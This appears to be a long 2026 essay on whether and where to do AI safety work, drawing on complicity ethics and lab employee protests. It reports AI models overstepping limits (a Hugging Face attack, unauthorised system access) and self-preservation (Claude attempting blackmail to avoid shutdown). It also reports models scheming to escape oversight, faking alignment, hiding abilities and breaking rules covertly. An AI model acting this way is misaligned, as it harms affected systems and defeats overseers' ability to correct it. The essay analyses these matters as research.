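If all four premises are true, people shouldn't work on AI safety. The three philosophers present the argument as a puzzle with a hard-to-believe conclusion, and invite readers to find the false premise.

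The first is the obvious candidate, since good enough safety work might prevent failure altogether. But if an early failure does 1 unit of damage and a late one does 100, safety work is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of never failing above 99 per cent. The philosophers doubt that this is achievable, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because causing damage takes less precision than preventing it.

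A bigger problem with the analogy is that a climber with a broken ankle stops climbing, but an accident at one AI company doesn't stop the others and may not stop even that company. If development continues, the world suffers the early failure and still faces the late one. The argument therefore depends on having some reason to think an early accident would halt development.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) argue in *AI Survival Stories* that much safety research has a hidden downside because it lowers the chance of a ban on AI research. They describe four ways humanity could survive: the science proves too hard, people ban the research, powerful AI turns out not to want to destroy us, or we can reliably detect and disable any AI that does. They think accidents are among the most likely causes of a ban. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city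 in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, so development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

The paper doesn't estimate this downside, but its model can show when it would matter. The probability of destruction is the product of the chances that each of the four routes fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose, as an invented example, that safety work adds 5 percentage points to the chance that alignment succeeds and takes 5 points off the chance of a ban. The paper's sample estimates then change as follows.

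| Outlook | Risk of destruction before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| All four routes have a 50 per cent chance | 6.25% | 6.19% |
| Alignment is the best hope | 21.6% | 20.7% |
| A ban is the best hope | 47.9% | 48.1% |

Safety work makes matters worse only in the last row, and only slightly. Abandoning it would be justified only if accidents affected the chance of a ban much more than safety work affects everything else. The calculation also leaves out the people in the city. Cappelen and colleagues accept that many accidents are worth preventing. They want more people to work on "accident leveraging", which means turning an accident or near miss into support for a ban.

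### The reply, and a partial test

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply published in the same journal, Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work. A company can dismiss a small accident as a glitch it has already fixed, while a huge one may come too late. There may be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough to win. People who did nothing to prevent an accident will also have little credibility when they campaign about it.

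They propose instead to mobilise workers who lose their jobs to AI. Unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and unions have more members than safety organisations. But they argue that only a rapid shock would unite workers, so the strategy might mean supporting faster automation in the short run. They concede that this is ethically dubious and could help authoritarians.

Cappelen and colleagues answered that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They only want campaigners to be ready when one happens. They also doubt that unrest over automation would produce a lasting ban. Their best historical example of such a ban is in New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. They point out that the Luddites failed, that unemployed Americans have little influence on Chinese policy, and that AI would be harder to give up once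 the economy depended on it.

This answer makes their position easier to accept but much less radical. If nobody should allow accidents, a safety researcher has no reason to stop preventing them. Some tension remains, because the original paper says supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, partly because liability prevents fewer accidents.

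The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026 is a partial test of this theory. In the following months, OpenAI agreed to let in outside assessors, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, and California sued, but no government banned frontier research. This suggests that a near miss is more likely to lead to extra checks than to a ban. It doesn't refute the theory, because a break-in at a software platform is far milder than a destroyed city.

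### Which safety work speeds up AI most?

One way to tell safety from capability is to check whether scores on a safety test improve simply because models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on general tests, then calculated how closely results on each safety benchmark followed that score. Many followed it closely, including popular tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge. A developer could therefore build a bigger model, do no safety work and still report progress on safety. Tests of social bias followed capability only weakly, and more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge.

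Such a correlation shows that some research labelled as safety would happen anyway because it is also capabilities research, but it doesn't prove that safety research speeds up AI. Later tests have focused more on behaviour that doesn't improve by itself as models get stronger. Cappelen and colleagues list several behaviours found in advanced models: plotting to escape oversight, pretending to accept new values during a test, hiding abilities and, in Claude's case, trying to blackmail a supervisor to avoid being shut down.

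Alignment training is still the kind of safety work most likely to speed up development, because it changes the product. But some of it adds little commercial value. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. Its rate of covert rule-breaking in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, though the model also became better at noticing that it was being tested, which may explain some of the drop. Few customers choose a chatbot for this reliability, but a company that wants AI agents to work unsupervised badly needs it.

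Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has a less certain effect. Understanding why a model fails could help engineers build a better one, but its most visible use so far has been to detect faults. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using interpretability and other methods. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its workings or training data, failed.

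Evaluations of dangerous capabilities don't directly improve a model, but they can give rivals ideas. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November review for this reason. One commenter on Christiano's post had a related worry about experiments that deliberately create scheming models, because a good scheme requires the same abilities as any other difficult plan.

Security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) mostly slows the race. Staff lose some time to access controls, and a rival that can't steal a model has to build its own. In 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems where it keeps its weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit, which gives the company a chance to notice. 80,000 Hours guesses that security work is useful even at an irresponsible company. But it can't stop rivals from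 learning from a model's answers, and protecting a company's lead helps only if the company uses that lead well.

Incident investigation probably adds least to capabilities. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, investigators first try to find out what the models did and why nobody noticed. The answers help companies prevent a repeat and give legislators and campaigners the facts they need for accident leveraging. The main risk is that a fix makes an unsafe deployment look acceptable again.

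### Where to do the work

The same project can have different effects depending on who employs the researcher. The table shows the usual pattern, which has many exceptions.

| Workplace | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Best models, data and computing power | Low, since salary and shares depend on the company | The employer decides | Highest |
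| Non-profit evaluator | Whatever each developer agrees to | No stake in sales, but needs developers' cooperation | Good for its own methods; developers may redact details about their models | Usually lower than at developers |
| Government institute | Some unreleased models, mostly through voluntary agreements | Separate from the companies, but answers to ministers | Secrecy rules and politics can limit it | Lower than at developers |
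| University | Public models and limited computing power | High, unless a company funds the work | Greatest | Lowest for doctoral students |

Access is the strongest reason to work inside a developer, as the fourth team's failure suggests, but even there it isn't guaranteed. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, but the team reportedly never got it. 80,000 Hours reports that several senior members left in the spring of 2024, citing a lack of support, and that OpenAI then dissolved the team. An applicant should ask how much computing power her team controls and who can take it away.

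Outsiders can sometimes get nearly the same access, as METR has at Anthropic, but only if the developer invites them, and it can decline to renew the invitation after an unwelcome report. Outside funding makes it easier for an evaluator to risk writing such a report.

Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can do technical work and also influence officials, though they usually don't write the rules themselves. 80,000 Hours notes that these institutes struggle to match the companies' salaries. That may be a reason for a researcher who can afford the pay cut to apply, because skilled people are harder for the institutes to replace.

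Shares greatly increase the companies' pay advantage, but they also give a safety researcher a financial stake in the outcome of her own tests. Governments and evaluators may worry about that stake if she later applies to work for them. It can also limit her freedom to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

Freedom to publish is valuable for test results, incident reports and evidence that a safety method fails, because outsiders can act on them. Its value is more mixed for alignment training, because a method that makes models more obedient may protect the public but also gives every company that adopts it a better product. A university researcher can't control who uses such a method once she publishes it, so she has to consider beforehand how much it could speed up the race. A developer's employee has to consider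 what her company will do with the advantage if it keeps the method secret.

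## Is it wrong to take the job if someone else would do it anyway?

An engineer who turns down a job at a frontier developer may delay the developer by only an hour or so a year, because someone else will do much of the work. This is a weaker excuse for taking the job than it sounds, since even an hour can matter a great deal when billions of people bear the risk. It also doesn't settle whether people share responsibility for what their employer does when they could not have prevented it. Philosophers have argued about such excuses since the 1970s, often using weapons research as an example.

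### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research for chemical warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will push the research faster.

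If only results matter, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. Williams thinks this reasoning misses something. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes, separates two complaints. The first is that utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best results, makes George responsible for what the keener man would do as well as for his own actions. The second is that it threatens his *integrity*, the fit between his actions and his deepest commitments, because he has to drop one of those commitments on account of what a stranger would otherwise do.

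Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, argues that people can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. For example, an atheist who still feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday morning is right to ignore the feeling. Glover also thinks that a person can care too much about his own virtue. In a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*, an angel uses an onion, the one thing a wicked old woman ever gave away, to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover argues that we can admire a man who can't bring himself to make weapons and still think he made the wrong choice.

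George's situation differs from that of most people with an offer from an AI company. He thinks chemical weapons research is bad, whereas many staff at frontier developers expect their work to cure diseases or make AI safer. Integrity gives George a reason to refuse that an engineer who believes in the company's work doesn't have, even if she is wrong about it. George also has no other way to support his family, while a good engineer has many.

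George also does some good by taking the job because he is less enthusiastic than the rival who would otherwise get it. An engineer might hope to do the same by working slowly. Glover warns that a scientist who tries this has to deceive his colleagues for years and may find it hard not to deceive people in the rest of his life.

### Does a small share count as nothing?

"It makes no difference" can mean that one person's share of the harm is too small to matter or that somebody else would do exactly the same thing, and these two claims need different answers.

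Glover uses a story about bandits to test the claim that an act does no harm if its effect is too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each steals one villager's plate of beans. A week later the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers are just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when small contributions add up to a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), which summarises his essay, also describes a "size illusion". A donation to famine relief will not end the famine, but it may save someone's life.

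Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* discusses a similar case invented by Derek Parfit. A thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. No single notch makes the victim feel any worse, but together they cause agony. Parfit's answer was that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Nefsky asks what puts an act in that set. If one torturer's turn changes nothing, he can say that it isn't one of the acts that together caused the pain.

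Neither story involves replacement. If one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the village loses the same number of beans. Glover is suspicious of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, because there is always someone willing to be a hired killer or a torturer, so the excuse could justify almost anything. But he doesn't think that asking "what if everyone did that?" defeats it. A full description of the scientist's choice has to mention that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. If every scientist in that position accepted, the outcome would be no worse.

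Glover bases his case for refusing on its side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do useful research elsewhere, which the next candidate might not have done. His refusal makes such work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. But Glover admits that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept.

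*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, argues more bluntly that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm anyway, refusing achieves nothing and the blame belongs to the others. This seems right, but few AI jobs are like this. The earlier estimates suggested that an extra recruit probably adds about half a job overall, so her refusal usually makes some difference.

### A small chance of a large harm

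*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) discusses a shopper who buys a chicken. The shop will probably order the same number next week whether or not she buys one, so her purchase seems harmless. But if shoppers together determine how many chickens farmers raise, some purchases must push an order over a threshold. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) expresses Kagan's reply numerically. If one purchase in N triggers an order for N more chickens, the expected effect of buying a chicken is 1/N × N, or one more chicken ordered.

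The same reasoning applies to an engineer's hour. Suppose that, after allowing for replacement, she gets her employer's next model ready one hour sooner. The company decides on releases at a monthly meeting, and a month has about 730 hours. In 729 cases out of 730, her hour changes nothing because the model waits for the same meeting. In the remaining case, the model is ready for an earlier meeting and comes out a month sooner. Her expected effect is

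1/730 × 730 hours = 1 hour.

Suppose that every month of haste adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people. A month of haste then causes 8 million expected deaths, and her hour of haste causes about 11,000. If the added risk is a thousand times smaller, her hour still causes 11. These inputs are invented, but they show how a tiny change in the timing of AI can have a substantial effect on people's lives.

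This calculation assumes that her hour is as likely as any other to be decisive. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) disputes this kind of reasoning. Supply chains often contain buffers, such as spare stock, that absorb small changes in demand. A shopper who knows about them can be confident that her purchase is not near a threshold. The engineer's company might similarly finish most models three weeks before the meeting. If she knows this and puts the chance that her hour matters at 1 in 73,000, the expected loss falls from 11,000 lives to 110.

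Slack in the schedule helps an engineer only if she has good evidence that it exists. If she doesn't know how much there is, she has to use an average, and companies in a race have a strong reason to remove slack. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky uses Budolfson's argument against appeals to very small chances and also questions appeals to very small differences.

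Nefsky also objects to Kagan that, in Parfit's torture case, the pain may increase so gradually that no single turn of the dial makes it worse. Nobody would then have even a small chance of making the decisive turn, because there wouldn't be one. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues that philosophers misdescribe such cases, because either many of the turns each do a little harm or a few of them do a lot. Nobody has settled this for pain, but the dispute matters less for the speed of AI development, because an hour is a definite amount of time even if nobody notices it.

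Kagan's reply doesn't work against complete replacement. If an equally good engineer would have saved the company the same hour in her place, her effect is zero, and it is still zero when multiplied by 8 billion. If the other candidate would have saved the company 90 minutes, her taking the job delays the model by half an hour. Anyone who still thinks it would be wrong for her to take the job needs a reason that doesn't depend on the difference she makes.

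### Sharing responsibility for what a company does

Christopher Kutz offers such a reason in his book *Complicity*, which Nefsky examines in detail. Kutz holds that people act together when each intends to do a part of a shared project. If two people work on a sandcastle and one of them fetches the water, both have built it. Each person is an "inclusive author" of what the group does, and is accountable for the results even if the others would have achieved them without that person's help.

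A person can be accountable for harm without having done wrong. Kutz imagines two friends on a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by putting the blanket on it. The first friend did nothing wrong, but because he shares in the picnic, he owes the gardener an apology or some help with the damage. An AI engineer's position is worse because she can't treat a disaster as an unforeseeable accident when her chief executive has warned about one. But Nefsky doubts that shared authorship of a harm is enough to make taking part wrong. She asks why joining the group would be wrong, rather than merely unfortunate, if the harm will be the same either way.

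Anthropic's staff share a project with one another but not with OpenAI's staff, since the two companies are trying to beat each other. On Kutz's account, an Anthropic engineer therefore shares in what Anthropic does with its models, but not in what OpenAI does when it hurries to catch up. Much of the danger from race dynamics is what Kutz calls "unstructured" harm, which arises without a shared project. His examples include the pollution caused by millions of separate drivers.

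Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They consider aid agencies that fed refugees in camps controlled by perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. They argue that a helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how central her contribution is, what she knows and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. A contribution can count even if it later proves unnecessary. Complicity is always a reason against acting, but other reasons can outweigh it, as the needs of starving refugees might.

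Suppose a developer is wrong to build more powerful models at its current speed. Lepora and Goodin's tests then give different results for four of its employees.

| Role | Contribution | Knowledge | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | Central, since no model exists without this stage | Usually good, because she sees early how capable the next model will be | Wants a more powerful model, though not a disaster |
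| Alignment researcher | Indirect; makes the model safer but may also make it easier to release | Often the best in the company, because finding failures is her job | Wants safety, and may also want her employer to win |
| Security engineer | Mostly prevents harm, but also protects the company's lead | Varies | Wants to stop thieves, as the company's critics do |
| Recruiter | Distant from any one model, but can bring in many engineers | Usually less technical, though executives' warnings are public | Wants the company to grow |

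The pretraining engineer is the most complicit and the security engineer probably the least. The alignment researcher's complicity depends on how her managers use her work. She helps to prevent the wrong if they use her test results to delay a release, but if they ignore her results and use her name to reassure the public, she contributes to it despite knowing more about the danger than most of her colleagues.

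It is easy to underestimate how much a recruiter adds. If she hires 40 engineers a year and another recruiter would have hired 36 equally good ones, she adds four engineers, which is more than any one of them adds. But each engineer chooses freely to join, so she is only partly responsible for their work. She is more responsible if she hides the risks from candidates or steers people who applied for safety jobs into capabilities work.

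### Risks that nobody agreed to

All of this assumes that the developer is doing something wrong. The most direct charge is that frontier developers expose everyone to a risk of death that almost nobody has agreed to.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes this charge against the company he was about to join. Carlsmith, a philosopher, left a large grant-maker to help design Claude's character. He thinks advanced AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

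People impose small risks on strangers all the time, for instance by driving. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the people it endangers. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also gain from roads, and the law makes drivers carry insurance. Someone who might die because of a foreign AI company has no comparable protection, and no insurer could compensate the victims if everybody died.

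The engineer in the worked example raises each person's chance of death by about 1 in 730,000, roughly the risk of driving a few hundred miles. No single person has much to complain about. But she adds the same risk to 8 billion lives, and thousands of her colleagues do something similar every year. Judging her conduct only by the largest risk she imposes on any one person repeats the bandits' mistake.

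Governments consent to other hazards on people's behalf, such as nuclear power stations, and a democratic government has a better claim to decide about the risks of AI than a company's board. But the American government speaks for only about 4 per cent of the people at risk. It has declined to forbid a level of risk rather than approved one, and the White House Accord is a voluntary promise by companies. Consent would also have to be informed, and the developers hold most of the information about their unreleased models. Even with informed consent, it is doubtful that a majority may accept a 10 per cent chance of death on behalf of a minority that objects. Carlsmith would ideally deny this power to governments and international projects as well, though he is less sure that this is feasible.

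Hoping to benefit people doesn't replace their consent either. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably help. On the other hand, no public policy has everyone's agreement, and if AI is delayed, some people will die of diseases it might have cured. Anyone who agrees with Glover that letting someone die can be as bad as killing has to count these deaths in full. But the gains and the dangers fall on different people. An 80-year-old with cancer may reasonably want AI to arrive quickly, whereas a healthy child has much more to lose.

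Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suspects that even a selfish person would do better to wait a few years for safer methods. In his view, the only good reason to build it now is that someone else will do so anyway, so a company building it relies on the same excuse as a person applying to work there.

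This excuse is more dangerous when companies use it, because each company that does so gives the others the same excuse. Carlsmith answers that some competitors would go ahead regardless, so a company that stopped would not be part of a general halt. This is a fair reason for a careful company not to shut down alone, but it does little to justify going faster, because the company's own speed may be part of what keeps its rivals racing. Carlsmith also warns that some people say "others will build it anyway" because they want to be part of the action.

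### Should anyone take these jobs?

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks nobody should work for the AI labs. The case for this position begins with the companies' main product, which is more powerful models. On this view, most of their safety work either improves that product or helps justify the next one. A recruit who hopes to warn outsiders will probably not see the most sensitive evidence, which goes to senior staff. She may also get only one chance to use what she sees. A recruit who hopes to change the company has to gain influence in it without adopting its assumptions. And anyone good enough to get hired could do useful work elsewhere.

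Elmore's position also depends on the claim that people underestimate how much money and status will change their beliefs and overestimate how much they will influence their colleagues. Zarkesh's experience gives this some support, since he recognised only after leaving Anthropic how much discomfort about his work had affected his reasoning.

A rule that covers every role is hard to defend, however. A security engineer who stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model protects people who have nothing to do with the company, and she can't do most of that work from outside. Glover objects to absolute prohibitions in general because their supporters have given up appealing to consequences and can justify the prohibitions only by intuition or some authority.

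A supporter can still defend the rule by its consequences, because people are bad at judging whether they are the exception. Suppose 100 applicants all believe they would do more good than harm, but only 30 are right. If those 30 would each do one unit of good and the other 70 would each do one unit of harm, the world is 40 units better off when all of them refuse. If the 30 would each do three units of good instead, the world is 20 units worse off when everyone refuses. The rule is therefore most convincing for capabilities work, where good intentions are least likely to change the result, and least convincing for roles such as security.

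Carlsmith defends a more permissive view. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, for much the same reasons Amodei gives, but his decision doesn't depend on this. He writes that a new employee usually strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, but that her own work can push in a better direction. He thinks Evan Hubinger, for example, is right to do safety work at Anthropic.

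Carlsmith's job concerns the document that describes how Claude should behave. Some safety researchers think this matters little, because the hard part is getting an AI to follow any instructions at all. He partly agrees, but thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe while obeying badly written instructions. Before he joined, he and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He says that if he can't do roughly as much public writing as he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

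He is less convincing about money. He plans to stay comfortable with his Anthropic shares losing value, but recognises they could still distort his judgement. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take shares at all when his work might show that a model was unsafe to release. The commenter has a point, because someone who wants to reduce this conflict can ask for a salary without equity or give the shares away.

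The most serious objection to Carlsmith's decision comes from his own premises. He believes the company might help cause human extinction, that nobody has an adequate plan to prevent this and that a wiser world would not allow the work. One reader called the essay a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and complained that Carlsmith had ignored campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith does say he might do more good elsewhere, but he declines to explain how he weighed the alternatives. His argument therefore shows that a person with his views can take such a job without contradiction, but not that the job was his best option. It also does little to justify a pretraining engineer with the same views taking a job there, since her work would add to the danger he hopes to reduce.

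Other people think the job needs no excuse because the risks are overstated. AI already helps people write software and do research, and it may help cure diseases. Predictions of extinction rest on arguments about systems that don't exist yet. If those arguments are wrong, a job at a frontier developer is like a job at any other company that makes a useful but imperfect product, and people who refuse it on principle slow down something good.

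The case for speeding up AI to save lives depends on how confident one is that haste is safe. About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths. Getting it a month sooner would save 500,000 lives, which outweighs the danger only if the month of haste adds less than about 1 in 16,000 to the chance of a disaster that kills everyone. An engineer who is 90 per cent sure that haste adds no danger, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it adds the 0.1 percentage points assumed earlier, should expect 800,000 deaths from the same month. On these numbers, she would have to be about 94 per cent sure that haste adds no danger for the expected deaths not to exceed the lives saved. That is a lot of confidence to have when her own employers say they are worried. The threshold would be lower if AI saved more lives, and higher if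 she also counted the generations who would never be born.

A person who excuses the harm in her work by saying she is replaceable also has to apply that argument to the benefits. If someone else would have done the same harm in her place, they would have produced the same benefits too, so she can't take full credit for them.

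## What have employees achieved by protesting, organising or resigning?

Staff at AI companies have made their employers give up a military contract, reinstate a chief executive and release former colleagues from promises to stay silent. Each took less than three months. None clearly slowed the race, though, and reinstating the chief executive may have sped it up. Employees have done best when they asked for something specific that their company could grant by itself without giving up much. A company that slows down gives up far more, especially if its rivals carry on.

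### Google's promise not to build weapons

In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter to the company's chief executive. They asked Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

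The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protest changed who did the work more than whether anyone did it. The pledge that employees had won from Google lasted until February 2025, when the company removed it from its principles. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained the new version partly by pointing to global competition for leadership in AI.

A group of Google staff has since asked for a broader rule, urging the company in 2026 to refuse all classified work. They argued that it could not otherwise be sure of avoiding harms such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026). Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* reports that worker groups at Google, Microsoft and Amazon also jointly demanded that all three companies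 reject the Pentagon's terms. A joint demand makes it harder for one company to take over work that another gives up, though it doesn't cover other suppliers such as Palantir.

### The threat that brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. OpenAI announced his return within a week, and three directors who focused on the safety of general AI lost their seats (Fortune, 2024). Altman still runs the company three years later.

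No other staff action in the industry has been so effective. The production formula used earlier, with α at 0.4, implies that losing 700 of 770 people would slow the company's progress by about 62 per cent. That probably understates the damage, because many of OpenAI's systems would have had nobody left who knew how to run them. However, the staff planned to continue the same research at Microsoft, so they threatened the company but not the pace of the field.

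Many of the employees who signed also had a financial reason to do so. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. The episode is a reason to doubt that employees will restrain a company, because OpenAI's employees used their power to overrule the board, which had the formal authority to restrain it.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

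Six months later, in May 2024, OpenAI lost its most prominent safety researchers when Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that two other researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already left that year. Leike accused the company of neglecting its "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term safety of general AI had left by August.

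OpenAI responded by setting up a Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) noted that its members would include Altman, whose leadership Leike had criticised. Altman stepped down from the committee that September, and it still exists. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, OpenAI announced the committee and the start of training for its next frontier model together, so the resignations don't seem to have delayed that model. The best-known people who resigned also stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new company to build superintelligence.

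Departing employees had more success with a narrower complaint, about OpenAI's exit agreements. These allowed the company to cancel vested shares, which employees had already earned the right to keep, if they refused to promise never to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI released most former staff from the promise and said it would not take back their shares.

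This worked because the documents proved the complaint was true, hardly anyone was willing to defend the practice, and OpenAI gave up little by ending it. The change also made later criticism easier, because departing OpenAI staff no longer have to risk most of what they own to speak publicly.

In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They argued that insiders had to hold the companies to account because few laws did. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that they wanted companies to lift confidentiality agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously.

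OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Platformer complained that the signatories called the company reckless without giving many details, though the agreements they objected to may have prevented them from giving more. California passed a law the following year that granted part of what they wanted, but no company accepted everything they asked for.

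### Pacing the Frontier

The largest staff letter so far, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. More than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies signed it at first, and the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported it, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). By September it had more than 1,300 signatures.

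They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They argued that AI might start to improve faster than people could understand or control it, in which case the world might need "the option to buy time".

Unlike most protesters, the employees had support from their bosses. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, adds OpenAI's chief research officer and its head of safety. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

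Signing was therefore fairly safe, and it is weaker evidence of an individual's convictions than Kokotajlo's refusal. But the letter showed employees of rival companies that many of their counterparts also wanted the option of slowing down. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed it, thought it would help establish "common knowledge" of the possible need for coordination. This matters because, in some of the race models described earlier, companies race only because they expect others to.

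Schulman had also hoped that companies would start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. Four months later, the companies have made more progress on them than the government has. The government's accord with the companies and its talks with China set no limit on the pace of AI development.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. By most accounts, he announced on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

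He said that many people at OpenAI had not taken the stakes to heart, while those at Anthropic understood the danger but believed that nobody else would behave responsibly, so they had to get there first. He thought that no private company should make that gamble, and that anyone who tried to rush through the alignment problem would need to be extraordinarily confident that no better path existed. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers toned down their public statements and admitted to more fear in private.

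According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which reproduces his posts in Turkish, he wrote that warnings such as the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American developers more feasible. He was less optimistic about preventing a global race, which he thought might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He told the Wall Street Journal that events could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

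Coxon had joined Anthropic only four months earlier. Employees there must stay six months before any shares vest, so he left with none, as he explained in Axios' *Scoop*. This makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company or himself for money. He did keep his shares in OpenAI, but he had little to gain from them by criticising both companies and calling for both to slow down.

In the same interview, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which is the main weakness in his evidence. His resignation was a judgement about where the race was leading. He expected Anthropic to compromise safety because he thought a company under pressure has to cut corners. He also thought that colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify going ahead.

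That judgement carried more weight because colleagues who stayed agreed with much of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his own estimate of the danger and said the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", Nolan reports. Two days after the resignation, Mikita Balesni, a researcher at OpenAI, also put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10 per cent.

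Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier, and Altman promised to match its commitment on outside evaluators. Coxon may have influenced both, but the timing alone does not show that he did.

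### What the Hugging Face breach had already changed

Much of the pressure on the companies began before Coxon resigned. About a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, Anthropic announced that its own models had entered outside systems without permission. The table separates events before his resignation from those after it.

| When in 2026 | Event | Could Coxon have caused it? |
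|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some evaluations | No; they were responding to the incidents |
| 28 July | Staff publish "Pacing the Frontier"; Altman says AI development may have to slow | No |
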